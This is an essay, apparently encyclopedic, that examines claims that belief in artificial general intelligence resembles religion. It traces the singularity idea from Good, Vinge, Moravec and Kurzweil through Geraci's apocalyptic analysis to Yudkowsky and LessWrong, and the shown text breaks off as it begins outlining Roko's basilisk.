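# Belief in AGI as a Kind of Religion: What Observers of AI Communities Claim and What the Evidence Shows

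## What people mean by AGI and by calling belief in it religious

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Many of the people trying to build it, and many of those trying to slow it down, expect it to transform or end human life within years or decades. Since the 1990s, scholars of religion, journalists and people who once worked in the field have compared this expectation with religious belief. Some of them mean that it repeats an old story about the end of the world. Others mean that it gives people a purpose and a circle of friends, that its communities behave like sects, or that believers won't listen to evidence. These are different claims, not all of them critical, and evidence for one often has no bearing on the others.

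### AGI and the people who expect it

The best-known definition of AGI comes from the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns output, so a machine could meet it without being conscious or thinking as people do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defines AGI more broadly, as AI that matches or exceeds people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. It also quotes a 1997 definition from writing on international security, which covered machines usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. In 2023 the AI laboratory Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI in place of a single threshold.

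Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field. The singularity is a predicted point at which machines surpass humans and change becomes too fast to foresee. People switch between these terms. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who complains that many now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or when they are really wondering whether the machine has a soul. The distinction matters for any comparison with religion, because most of the parallels are with the belief that a singularity will break history in two, while expecting AGI in OpenAI's sense is a prediction about the labour market.

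By September 2026 some people thought AGI had already arrived. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Shortly before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an extremely vague term, according to 吴 (2026) in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a Chinese article on how the companies' definitions differ. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI came with the language models of 2023 at the latest. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term early,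 told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first. Whether "AGI will come by 2030" is true, false or already fulfilled may therefore depend on what the speaker means by AGI, which makes it hard to check whether events have proved a believer wrong.

The companies that appear most often in accounts of this belief are OpenAI, Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and Google DeepMind. The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers and campaigners who try to stop advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Some of them work at those companies. The rationalists are a community that grew up around the web forum LessWrong. They aim to reason better, and AI is one of their main concerns. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good, and it was an early funder of AI safety work. An insider is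 someone who works at an AI company or belongs to a community that formed around AGI.

Chatbot users who treat the machine as divine are a different group from the people who build AI, and findings about the users do not apply to the builders. In *Prompts and Prayers*, Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) report that some users believe God or Satan speaks through ChatGPT. They collected 2,051 texts from six Reddit forums by searching for phrases such as "AI god" and "pray to AI", so their data cannot show how common such talk is.

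### Religion by content and by function

Scholars have never agreed on what a religion is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* divides their definitions into two families. Substantive definitions identify religion by belief in a special kind of reality, with gods, salvation and an afterlife as the familiar signs. The Victorian anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion, at minimum, as "belief in spiritual beings". Clifford Geertz, a twentieth-century anthropologist, required symbols and rituals that refer to "a general order of existence", a definition broad enough to include Buddhism and Daoism. Functional definitions identify religion by what a belief does for people, regardless of its content. Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, counted as religion any system of practices that unites people into a single moral community. The theologian Paul Tillich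 counted as religion whatever concern organises a person's values.

An engineer who expects AGI within five years might move to San Francisco to work on it, share a house with others who expect it too, and stop paying into a pension because she doubts that pensions will matter. She does not pray, and the AGI she expects is a computer program that she and her colleagues are writing. Tylor would say that she has no religion. Geertz would agree, because he considered symbols and rituals secular if they lacked a metaphysical framework, however strongly people felt about them. By Tillich's definition she does have a religion, because AGI is the concern by which she ranks everything else. Durkheim would agree with Tillich if the household also held its members to shared rules about how a decent person spends the years before AGI arrives.

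The philosopher Kevin Schilbrack limits religion to things that are not empirical and that nothing empirical has produced, so that his definition includes spirits and the Dao but excludes nations and economies. A superintelligence would be a product of chips, electricity and human labour, so under this definition she fails the first test even more clearly.

The functional test is so broad that scholars have used it to count Marxism, nationalism, capitalism, white supremacy, anti-racism and celebrity fandom as religions. Anyone who defines religion as whatever gives people an orientation in life will find it in every society, though the Stanford entry notes that this result comes from the definition and is not a discovery. The sociologist Eileen Barker (2014) writes in *The Not-So-New Religious Movements* that definitions are neither true nor false, only more or less useful. "Quasi-religious"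 is the cautious word for cases like the engineer's. It means resembling religion in some respects without gods, worship or church membership.

### Last things, and the word "cult"

Much of the comparison between belief in AGI and religion concerns beliefs about how the present world ends. Svenungsson's *Millenarianism* (2022) defines eschatology as any doctrine about the last things, and apocalypticism as the kind of eschatology in which history runs on a fixed course, a crisis is close and good will triumph over evil. Millenarianism is a narrower form of apocalypticism, named after the thousand-year reign of Christ and the martyrs in the Book of Revelation. In wider use, it means the expectation that a transformed order will soon replace the present one. Svenungsson reserves the word for Christian history. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021), an entry in a dictionary of apocalyptic movements,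 extends it to secular cases such as strands of Marxism, and to UFO groups that expect extraterrestrials to intervene.

The encyclopedia article *New Religious Movements* reproduces the historian Norman Cohn's list of five features of the salvation that millenarians hope for: it is collective, earthly, imminent, total, and brought about or helped by supernatural powers. A forecast that AI will abolish disease and poverty for everyone within ten years has the first four features but lacks the fifth, unless a very intelligent machine counts as a supernatural power. Pessimistic forecasts are as open to the comparison with millenarianism as optimistic ones. CenSAMM describes a progressive form of millenarianism, in which people work to remove suffering from the world, and an avertive form, in which the right human response can still prevent a catastrophe. Hopes for AI look more like the progressive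 form, and warnings about it look more like the avertive form.

"Cult" is a worse term. In everyday speech it implies brainwashing, fraud and abuse, and Barker objects that researchers who want to find out whether a group abuses its members cannot start by defining it as one that does. Since the 1970s scholars have tended to write "new religious movement" instead. Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024), who study such movements, add that people who use the word "cult" may mean different things by it, such as a controlling environment, a charismatic leader or merely strange beliefs. They recommend asking each speaker which. They make an exception for survivors of abuse, if the word helps them describe what they went through. Defenders of the word reply that "right wing" and "neurotic" are vague too and that people manage with them. That seems reasonable for conversation, but it is less fair to a group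 of researchers when a critic calls them a cult for their odd opinions and the audience hears an allegation of abuse.

### Four claims and the evidence each would need

To call belief in AGI religious can be to make any of four claims:

1. The beliefs resemble religious ones in content.
2. The beliefs do for people what religion does.
3. The groups have the organisation of religious groups.
4. People hold the beliefs regardless of evidence.

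None of these claims implies another. For example, a physicist who belongs to no community could have excellent evidence for a view of the future that matches the Book of Revelation point for point.

Resemblance in content is the easiest to show because it requires only texts. The researcher compares what believers have written with religious doctrine, as the scholar of religion Robert Geraci did using a set of criteria for apocalyptic thought. Cheres and colleagues make a table that pairs the singularity with the apocalypse, superintelligence with God, digital immortality with resurrection, and a prompt (the text that a user types into a chatbot) with a prayer. The last pairing shows the risk of this method, because almost any request looks like a prayer to someone searching for prayers. A convincing case needs specific parallels that fit AGI better than they fit warnings about, for example,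 nuclear war. Evidence that believers took the idea from a religious source would strengthen the case further, but the forecast could still be right.

People's published arguments rarely show what a belief does for them. Researchers need interviews, surveys or long observation to learn whether people draw purpose, friendship and moral rules from the belief, and what happens to these when someone stops believing. They also need a comparison group, because people may get just as much of all three from a hospital ward, a political campaign or an ordinary start-up.

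Barker lists organisational features to look for in a young religious movement. Its members are mostly converts, who tend to be more zealous than people born into a faith, though new recruits also often leave quickly. Members come from an untypical part of society; the movements that became visible in the 1970s drew disproportionately on young, well-educated, white, middle-class people. Many movements have a charismatic founder who has wide authority over followers' lives and answers to no one. Members draw sharp lines between themselves and outsiders, who regard them with suspicion. Much of this would also fit a technology company, and Barker warns that no activity is typical of new religions but untypical of old ones. Evidence about power would be more useful, such as who can overrule the leader, how the group treats dissent, and how much a person loses by leaving. Barker also warns against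 mistaking a leader's traits for those of ordinary members, which is easy to do when the evidence about a company is a handful of remarks by its founder.

The claim that people believe regardless of evidence is the most damaging of the four and the hardest to establish. Establishing it requires a record of what somebody predicted, what happened, and whether they changed their mind. Religious history has clear cases because some prophets gave dates. Harold Camping announced on Family Radio that Judgement Day would fall on 21 May 2011. Barker writes that after such a failure, members may grow more enthusiastic, recalculate the date (as William Miller did at the "Great Disappointment" of 1844), or decide that the event took place in the spirit world.

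The nearest equivalent in AI is a timeline, meaning a person's estimate of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. Forecasters should revise their dates when they learn something, so a changed timeline is not in itself a recalculated doomsday. It would count against them if their dates slipped only when they expired, or moved for reasons no outsider could check. The vagueness of "AGI" makes this harder to judge, for sceptics' claims as well as believers'. Musser recalls that the field used to redraw the line between machine and human after each advance, such as programs that won at chess or Go, to keep the two apart, whereas the leading companies now try to erase it. A sceptic who finds a new reason to deny real intelligence after every advance is as open to the charge as a believer who keeps postponing the date.

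### Conviction, fervour and commitment

Conviction is how sure someone is that transformative AI is coming. Fervour is the intensity of the language they use about it. Commitment is what they do or give up because of the belief, such as a job, money or years of work. Observers often judge conviction by fervour, but a person can be very sure and still speak calmly.

Fervent language about AGI is weak evidence of conviction. At a briefing in September 2026, a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, and he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (*The New Stack*, quoted in Siegler's 2026 *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He was explaining that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and had already called it a "gray, fuzzy thing", though the phrase sounds like a confession of faith when quoted alone. Siegler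 concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. In *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion*, Singler and Eiviler (2025) describe talk about AI as ranging from the seriously religious to the ironic, the parodic and the metaphorical. They argue that people without any faith also use religious words, because a shared religious culture is the most common resource for explaining what is hard to put into words. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at ten per cent may well sound like a prophet, because even a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying is alarming.

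Commitment is better evidence of belief, but only in proportion to the sacrifice it involves. Resigning and giving up a fortune in shares is stronger evidence of a researcher's beliefs than accepting a highly paid job at an AI company, which many people would do without believing in AGI.

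## 1965 to 2010: the singularity and the first comparisons with religion

The beliefs about machines that scholars first called religious came from about half a dozen writers, most of them mathematicians, engineers or computer scientists. The comparison with religion is easier to judge once the reader knows their arguments.

### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. By an ultraintelligent machine he meant one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. His argument then runs:

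1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design machines better than any person could.
3. The machines it designed would be better designers still, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".
4. People would never need to invent anything again, provided that the first machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

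The third step is the doubtful one, because it fails if improvements become harder to find faster than the designers become better at finding them. Good (1962) had considered a similar problem three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he would have bet against it. If it did have one, he put his hope in specially bred human geniuses.

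Good was an atheist who liked religious jokes. He wrote in 1962 that if the machines gave sensible advice and came in impressive enough boxes, the world would at last have an effective *deus ex machina*, the god whom ancient dramatists lowered onto the stage to rescue the plot. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* describes a 1998 biographical note in which Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from holding the machines back. He still thought ultraintelligence was coming, but no longer thought it would save people.

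Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the idea its lasting name at a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a singularity because existing models of the future would stop working at that point. He listed four routes to it: intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for thirty years, so Vinge added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

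He also wrote that if he was wrong, people would see computer hardware stop improving in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever wake up. In notes from 2003, printed with the essay in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he kept his dates and added what he thought was the strongest objection, that people might never learn to write good enough software. He expressed it as a half-serious law that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under that law, every doubling of hardware power adds the same amount to what software can do, so exponential growth in hardware produces steady progress and no runaway.

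Vinge's essay contains several religious themes. He raises the prospect of immortality, and he ends by endorsing the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it has grown beyond our comprehension. But Vinge also thought the singularity might exterminate humanity, and he worried that an immortal mind of fixed size would come to resemble a repeating tape loop. He admitted he would feel more comfortable watching these events from a thousand years away than from twenty.

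### Leaving the body

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, explains how he predicted when computers would match the speed of the human brain. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion operations a second to detect edges and motion as well as the human retina does. He scaled this up to the whole brain by the number of neurons, which gave ten trillion operations a second. He then extrapolated the falling price of computing and predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach that speed between 2020 and 2030. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, which raised the requirement to 100 trillion, but prices were falling faster by then, so the date hardly changed.

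This method estimates when the hardware will be available but not when the programs will be. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, answered that AI had tended to improve at the pace at which researchers got faster machines.

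In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec combined the forecast with a proposal for escaping death. He reasoned that if a person is a pattern of activity in a brain, then a machine that reproduces the pattern is that person. He imagined a robot surgeon copying a brain layer by layer into a computer, a procedure now called uploading. An uploaded mind could copy itself and so would never have to die. He thought that with enough computing power, such minds could even simulate the dead closely enough to bring them back.

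Ray Kurzweil, who invented a reading machine for the blind, brought these ideas to a much larger public in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He treated Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as one case of a "law of accelerating returns" under which both evolution and technology advance exponentially.

The extropians turned this into a philosophy of life. The philosopher Max More co-founded their magazine, *Extropy*, in California in 1988, and the Extropy Institute grew out of it. They were an early branch of transhumanism, the movement to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence through technology. On their mailing list, where the young Eliezer Yudkowsky was a regular, people argued about uploading, nanotechnology and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them).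 More offered extropianism as a replacement for religion that would give life meaning without gods, faith or worship. If religion is defined by the role it plays in people's lives, he had conceded much of the comparison before anyone made it.

### The dates that have come due

Good guessed in 1962 that his intelligence explosion would come in 1978. In the 1965 paper he called an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not before the end of the century. Both dates passed without such a machine. His undated guess that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry has held up better, since today's leading AI models are neural networks.

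Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023, and by then no machine had surpassed people in every area. His wider range extends to 2030. Kurzweil's best-known dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, have also not yet passed.

Moravec was right about hardware and too optimistic about robots. He expected cheap machines to match his estimate of the brain's computing power in the 2020s, and graphics cards for home computers now do. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that by 2010 there would be person-sized robots that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. By 2010 people could buy a robot vacuum cleaner, but no robot that could do the other chores. The same article gives 2040 as the date for a machine with human intellectual abilities.

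Moravec also changed his dates for humanlike machines. The changes look like ordinary forecasting by an optimist, though a suspicious reader might compare them to William Miller's recalculations of the Second Coming. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, lists them himself. In 1978 he thought a crash programme might produce such machines in ten years. He gave twenty years in later versions of the article, and forty in both his 1988 and 1998 books. Each forecast was for a cheaper machine than the last, from a project costing billions down to a thousand-dollar computer. He gave up the ten-year figure well before the ten years were over, when it became clear that nobody would pay for the project, and he published his calculations so that anyone could redo them.

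Kurzweil's record is harder to settle because he marked much of it himself. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he counted 89 of 108 predictions from his 1999 book as "entirely correct" by the end of 2009. Assessors on the forum LessWrong later marked the same book's predictions for 2019. According to Slashdot, they judged 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 52 per cent false and 15 per cent weakly false. The two sets of predictions cover different years, so the gap does not measure how generously Kurzweil marks. The low scores are unlikely to reflect hostility, though, since LessWrong's members take superintelligence as seriously as he does. Many of the failed predictions had little to do with AI. For example, he expected phone calls with projected images so lifelike that people could mistake the caller for someone in the room.

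### Noble and the medieval roots of invention

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that technology and religion, usually thought of as opposites, grew up together in the West. Early Christian writers mostly saw the practical arts as irrelevant to salvation. From about the ninth century, some began to treat them as a way to recover the knowledge, command over nature and immortality that Adam had lost at the Fall. Later in the Middle Ages, many expected a new age of the world to begin soon, and invention became a way to prepare for it. Noble traced this hope through Francis Bacon and the founders of modern science to nuclear weapons, space flight, genetic engineering and AI in the twentieth century. He saw in AI the old wish to free an immortal mind from a mortal body. He thought the hope did harm because engineers who dream of transcendence pay too little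 attention to what ordinary people need.

Noble's case is strongest where inventors gave Christian reasons for their work. But medieval Europeans gave Christian reasons for nearly everything they did, so stating such reasons does not show that piety produced an invention. To extend his case to the atheists of AI, Noble must also assume that people can inherit a religious purpose without knowing it. His book shows that the hope of improving on the human condition by technical means is old and was once openly Christian, but it does not establish whether Moravec got that hope from the Christian tradition.

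### Geraci's three features

Robert Geraci tried to make the comparison exact. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation in the present world, desire for a new heavenly world, and the transformation of humans into purified bodies so that they can live there. His ancient texts included 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. He then looked for the same elements in popular science, mainly in Moravec's *Mind Children* and *Robot* and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near*, with support from Marvin Minsky, Kevin Warwick, Hugo de Garis and David Levy. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010) sets out the matches with page references.

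He began with alienation. In the ancient texts, evil rules the world and the faithful suffer under it. The speakers in 1 Enoch complain, "We hoped to be the head and have become the tail". Moravec and Kurzweil complain about the body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death.

In the apocalyptic texts, God defeats evil and then sets up a kingdom, which is the new world. The new world in the AI books is cyberspace, where minds can learn whatever they like. Those minds later spread through the cosmos and turn it into an enormous thinking computer, which Kurzweil describes as the universe waking up.

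The ancient authors thought that sinful human beings could not enter the kingdom as they were and would receive new bodies, glorified and angelic. Moravec and Kurzweil expect minds to move into robots and then to do without physical bodies altogether. They also expect the dead to return as simulations.

Geraci added that both groups believe the outcome is certain. The apocalyptic writers based their certainty on God's plan, while Moravec and Kurzweil based theirs on evolution and the exponential growth of technology. De Garis suggested that the laws of physics might guarantee superintelligent machines.

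Resurrection is the best of these matches. People can expect computers to get faster without expecting the dead to return, so the promise calls for some further explanation, and a religious inheritance is a reasonable one. Alienation is the weakest match, because the complaint in 1 Enoch is about being ruled by sinners, whereas Moravec objects to death, which has bothered people of every religion and none. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, an extract from a later book, Geraci notes that most ancient apocalyptic believers objected to sinful bodies and not to having bodies at all, whereas Moravec sounds closer to Plato. The three features also leave out judgement, although Revelation devotes a good deal of space to the damned. Geraci recorded disagreements among the writers he studied: Warwick wanted people to become cyborgs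 and keep their bodies, and Levy did not commit himself.

Geraci argued that Jewish and Christian apocalypticism had produced these hopes, not just that it resembled them. His best evidence was a comparison with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhism allow objects to be sacred. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. According to Geraci, Japanese writers welcomed robots into this world instead of hoping to escape into the robots' world. We would expect this if religion shapes what people want from machines, but the comparison covers only two countries, and Japan and the United States differ in many other ways. Geraci writes in *Engineering Prophecies* that Arthur C. Clarke and other science fiction influenced Moravec more directly. Christian ideas may well have reached Moravec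 through science fiction, though this would be hard to prove.

### Prestige and money

For his book *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci also interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of Second Life, an online world in which people live through invented characters. He wanted to know what the apocalyptic promises accomplished. He concluded that authors who rejected God still borrowed the theme of salvation because it gave their books cultural authority, which helped win public interest and research money.

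The evidence in Geraci's article of the same year includes a series of conferences on merging nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science, which officials of the US National Science Foundation organised from 2001. One of those officials, William Sims Bainbridge, later helped to found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group devoted to uploading minds. Kurzweil told Congress that human beings were "not staying with the limitations of biology" when he spoke in support of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003. A congressional committee discussed the singularity in a 2007 report. Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, opened on a NASA campus with money from Google, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate course.

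So believers in the singularity had access to people with money and power, but it is unclear whether the religious theme helped them get it. Geraci says that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology, but legislators had commercial and military reasons to spend that money, and it was not for AI. Isolating the effect of promising salvation would require comparing Kurzweil's success with that of someone who made equally bold forecasts without promising eternal life.

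### A transhumanist's version

James Hughes, a sociologist and a director of the World Transhumanist Association, made the comparison with religion from inside the movement. *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (Hughes, 2008), his chapter in an academic volume on global catastrophes, grouped hopes and fears about technology with revolutionary socialism and fascism, movements that claimed to rest on science or the nation but still promised a transformed world.

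Scholars often contrast progressive millennialism with a catastrophic kind, in which the world gets worse until a disaster destroys it and a new order replaces it. Christians have long held both views. Some expect Christ to return before the thousand years of peace, while others expect the church to build that peace before he returns. Kurzweil's smooth upward curves belong with progressive millennialism, and forecasts that machines will exterminate humanity resemble the catastrophic kind, although many of them don't end in paradise.

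Hughes thought that the various forms of millennialism lead people to overestimate or underestimate the risk of catastrophe, and to become fatalistic or respond in unsuitable ways. People may neglect precautions because they believe either that progress is guaranteed or that doom is certain. Hughes opened by objecting to those who dismiss all such talk as millennial hysteria, and he did not conclude that the forecasts were false. He wanted forecasters to recognize these tendencies in themselves so that they could assess the risks better. Kurzweil's errors about 2019 lean toward optimism, as one would expect of a progressive millennialist, though inventors with products to sell tend to err in that direction too.

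Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, called the chapter excellent in Cannon (2008), *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*. He already believed in both resurrection and technology, so the resemblance did not embarrass him.

### "The rapture of the nerds"

Many American evangelicals believe in the Rapture, when Christ will lift the faithful bodily into heaven and leave everyone else behind. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. The phrase caught on, usually as "the rapture of the nerds". People who use it as a put-down tend to forget that the singularity does happen in the novel.

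Several of the mockers were known for their own fiction about the singularity. Charles Stross, in an interview quoted by Canavan (2008), complained that other writers had turned Vinge's idea into "magic pixie dust that could do anything". He was criticizing lazy plotting more than belief. Cory Doctorow, who later wrote the comic novel *The Rapture of the Nerds* with Stross, said in an article about Kurzweil on the Lifeboat Foundation website that he still could not tell whether the singularity was a spiritual or a technological belief.

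Proponents of the singularity responded to the comparison in different ways. When the novelist William Gibson spoke of a "Geek Rapture", Singularity Weblog's *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* replied that the singularity was atheist, since it would make gods redundant and use science to give people the powers that believers had imagined God to have. This reply rejects the idea of worship but more or less admits that the beliefs are similar. Kurzweil was comfortable with religious language, calling his work a "spiritual quest" and writing of the need for a new religion. But he defended his predicted dates by pointing to trends in technology, and said that doubters went wrong by picturing progress as a straight line.

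Kurzweil's defence is the better one because it includes evidence that can be checked. Geraci grants that a chart of past progress is at least more promising evidence than a vision in the night. But he objects that exponential growth cannot continue for ever and that the charts leave out economic limits and surprises. An economist might raise the same objections to any long extrapolation without mentioning religion.

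### From a few authors to working researchers

Geraci chose Moravec and Kurzweil because they were influential and promised a new world and eternal life. A close reading can establish what is in their books, but the people who build robots and write AI programs may believe something else, and Geraci's own fieldwork suggests that many did.

Geraci visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had made his career. Many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, though many of the older staff had read *Mind Children* and quite a few graduate students knew the ideas from science fiction. He also surveyed robot hobbyists, partly through the website robots.net, and found that 30 per cent had read at least one book of the apocalyptic kind. Geraci considered this a sign of wide popularity, but 70 per cent of these enthusiasts had read none, and those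 who had read one did not necessarily believe it. He conceded that most Western robotics research does not and cannot depend on such promises.

The June 2008 issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for some 385,000 engineers and other professionals, is similarly ambiguous evidence. Geraci took its special report on the singularity as proof that engineers were treating the idea seriously. Yet by his account, most of the contributors thought the singularity was very distant or impossible, even though most accepted that the brain is a kind of computer.

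Belief may have been more common in AI than in robotics. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, said that singularity books were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops. But Lanier was an opponent of the belief, and nobody counted the books to check his claim. Better evidence would come from living among researchers for months, as the anthropologist Stefan Helmreich did in the 1990s with scientists who were trying to create artificial life in computers. Geraci credits him with noticing the religious side of that research early.

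Geraci's scheme is still in use. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, applies a longer version to people who warn that AI may kill everyone, and argues on that basis that their warnings should carry less weight in policy. This version has six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot's example of a secular rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. A scheme broad enough to cover asteroid films will also fit most accounts of a danger that people might survive.

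Geraci's three features are narrower than that, as their poor fit with the earlier writers shows. Good wanted superhuman machines to help with the problems of the Cold War and later expected them to cause human extinction. Vinge could imagine immortality but was uneasy about it. Both forecast superhuman machines as confidently as Moravec did, so the forecast does not depend on a longing for heaven.

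## From 2000: the AI safety community and the charge of being a cult

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a regular on the extropians' mailing list, wanted superintelligence sooner than almost anyone else there. As a teenager in 1996 he wrote *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay that presented a smarter-than-human mind as the answer to disease, old age and hunger. In 2000 he published *The Singularitarian Principles*, a charter for people who thought creating such a mind was desirable and were working to bring it about. The same year he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which set out to build one. Within a few years he concluded that his original plan could have killed everyone if it had worked.

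### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In autobiographical essays from 2008, Yudkowsky reconstructed his early argument for building a mind far cleverer than ours as fast as possible. He had reasoned that if some things are objectively right and worthwhile, such a mind is more likely than we are to discover them, and will then act on them. If nothing is objectively right or worthwhile, no one can build anything that does harm in any sense that matters. Either way, people should build the mind and let it decide what to do next.

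The weak point is the assumption that a mind that knows what is right will want to do it. Yudkowsky did not see this at first. Around 2000 he began to consider, as a precaution, how a designer could deliberately give a machine good aims in case it could not simply discover morality. In 2001 he published a long treatment of the problem, *Creating Friendly AI*. Over the next couple of years, the precaution became his main plan. He came to think of an AI as a process that steers the world towards whatever its design specifies, with no conscience to notice a mistake in the specification. He later blamed himself for retreating one step at a time instead of dropping the old position at the first sign of trouble.

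This case counts against the claim that people in this community believe regardless of evidence. Yudkowsky gave up the first belief even though he had founded an institute on it and no failed prophecy forced him to. His publications from 2000 and 2001 confirm that his position was changing. His reasons are harder to check, because they come from essays meant to teach readers how to change their minds, and people tend to simplify stories they tell for that purpose. He was also responding to an argument rather than to test results, since nobody in 2000 had a machine on which to test either view.

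Both before and after his reversal, Yudkowsky expected superintelligence, thought its arrival would settle humanity's future and made it his life's work. In the terms of the dictionary entry on millenarianism, he moved from the progressive form to the avertive one. Émile Torres, who spent ten years in these circles and now criticises them, goes further. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres argues that even the most extreme pessimists want AGI as soon as it is safe, because they expect it to bring immortality and a future among the stars. That may be true of Yudkowsky, but the reversal still had consequences, because someone with his earlier belief would try to speed up an AI project that someone with his later belief would try to stop.

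### A warning from the founder

Yudkowsky began writing the Sequences in 2006. These several hundred blog posts taught readers how to reason better, partly because he thought people needed the practice before they could discuss AI sensibly. They became the founding texts of LessWrong, which opened in 2009. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) began teaching the community's methods in workshops, and the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many prominent safety researchers say that Yudkowsky's essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction helped bring them into the field. Most academics stayed away, and Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

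Yudkowsky had written about this danger before LessWrong existed. His essay *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*, dated 12 December 2007 in a later LessWrong rerun, opens with a news report that Wikipedia's top administrators had become obsessed with banning critics. He had not checked the report, but he argued that it could be true even though there is nothing sinister about wanting to organise the world's knowledge. People divide others into insiders and outsiders, compete for status and think too well of whatever they already admire, even when their cause is good.

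He compared a group to a house in hot weather, which stays cool only while the air conditioning is running. Calling the group "rationalist", he argued, helps no more than hanging a sign on the house that reads "Cold!". He mentioned the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, an earlier movement that had reason as its rallying cry and went "semicultish". He therefore thought people should ask how much cultishness a group has and where, rather than whether it is a cult. Scientists do something similar when they check whether journals favour famous authors and whether hiding authors' names from reviewers helps.

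He advised readers to keep making the effort and left particular techniques to other essays. One of these, "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", dealt with what happens to a group when its doubters leave. In "Cultish Countercultishness", written later that month, he warned against checklists. A nervous member might read that cults deprive people of sleep, notice that his own group sleeps well and stop worrying, which is like deciding that an animal without fur cannot be a cat.

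The essays show that Yudkowsky, the community's founder, took the risk of it becoming a cult seriously, but he gave outsiders no way to tell whether the community was working to reduce that risk. A group that reads a warning against groupthink and agrees with it can also feel safer than it should. LessWrong's members later reposted the Sequences one at a time for discussion. This looks like scripture study to a suspicious observer, though university seminars treat their set books in much the same way.

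### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko posted an argument that has followed the community ever since. In outline:

1. A superintelligence with good aims would want to have existed earlier, since every day of delay costs lives.
2. It cannot act on the past, but people living now can try to predict what it will do.
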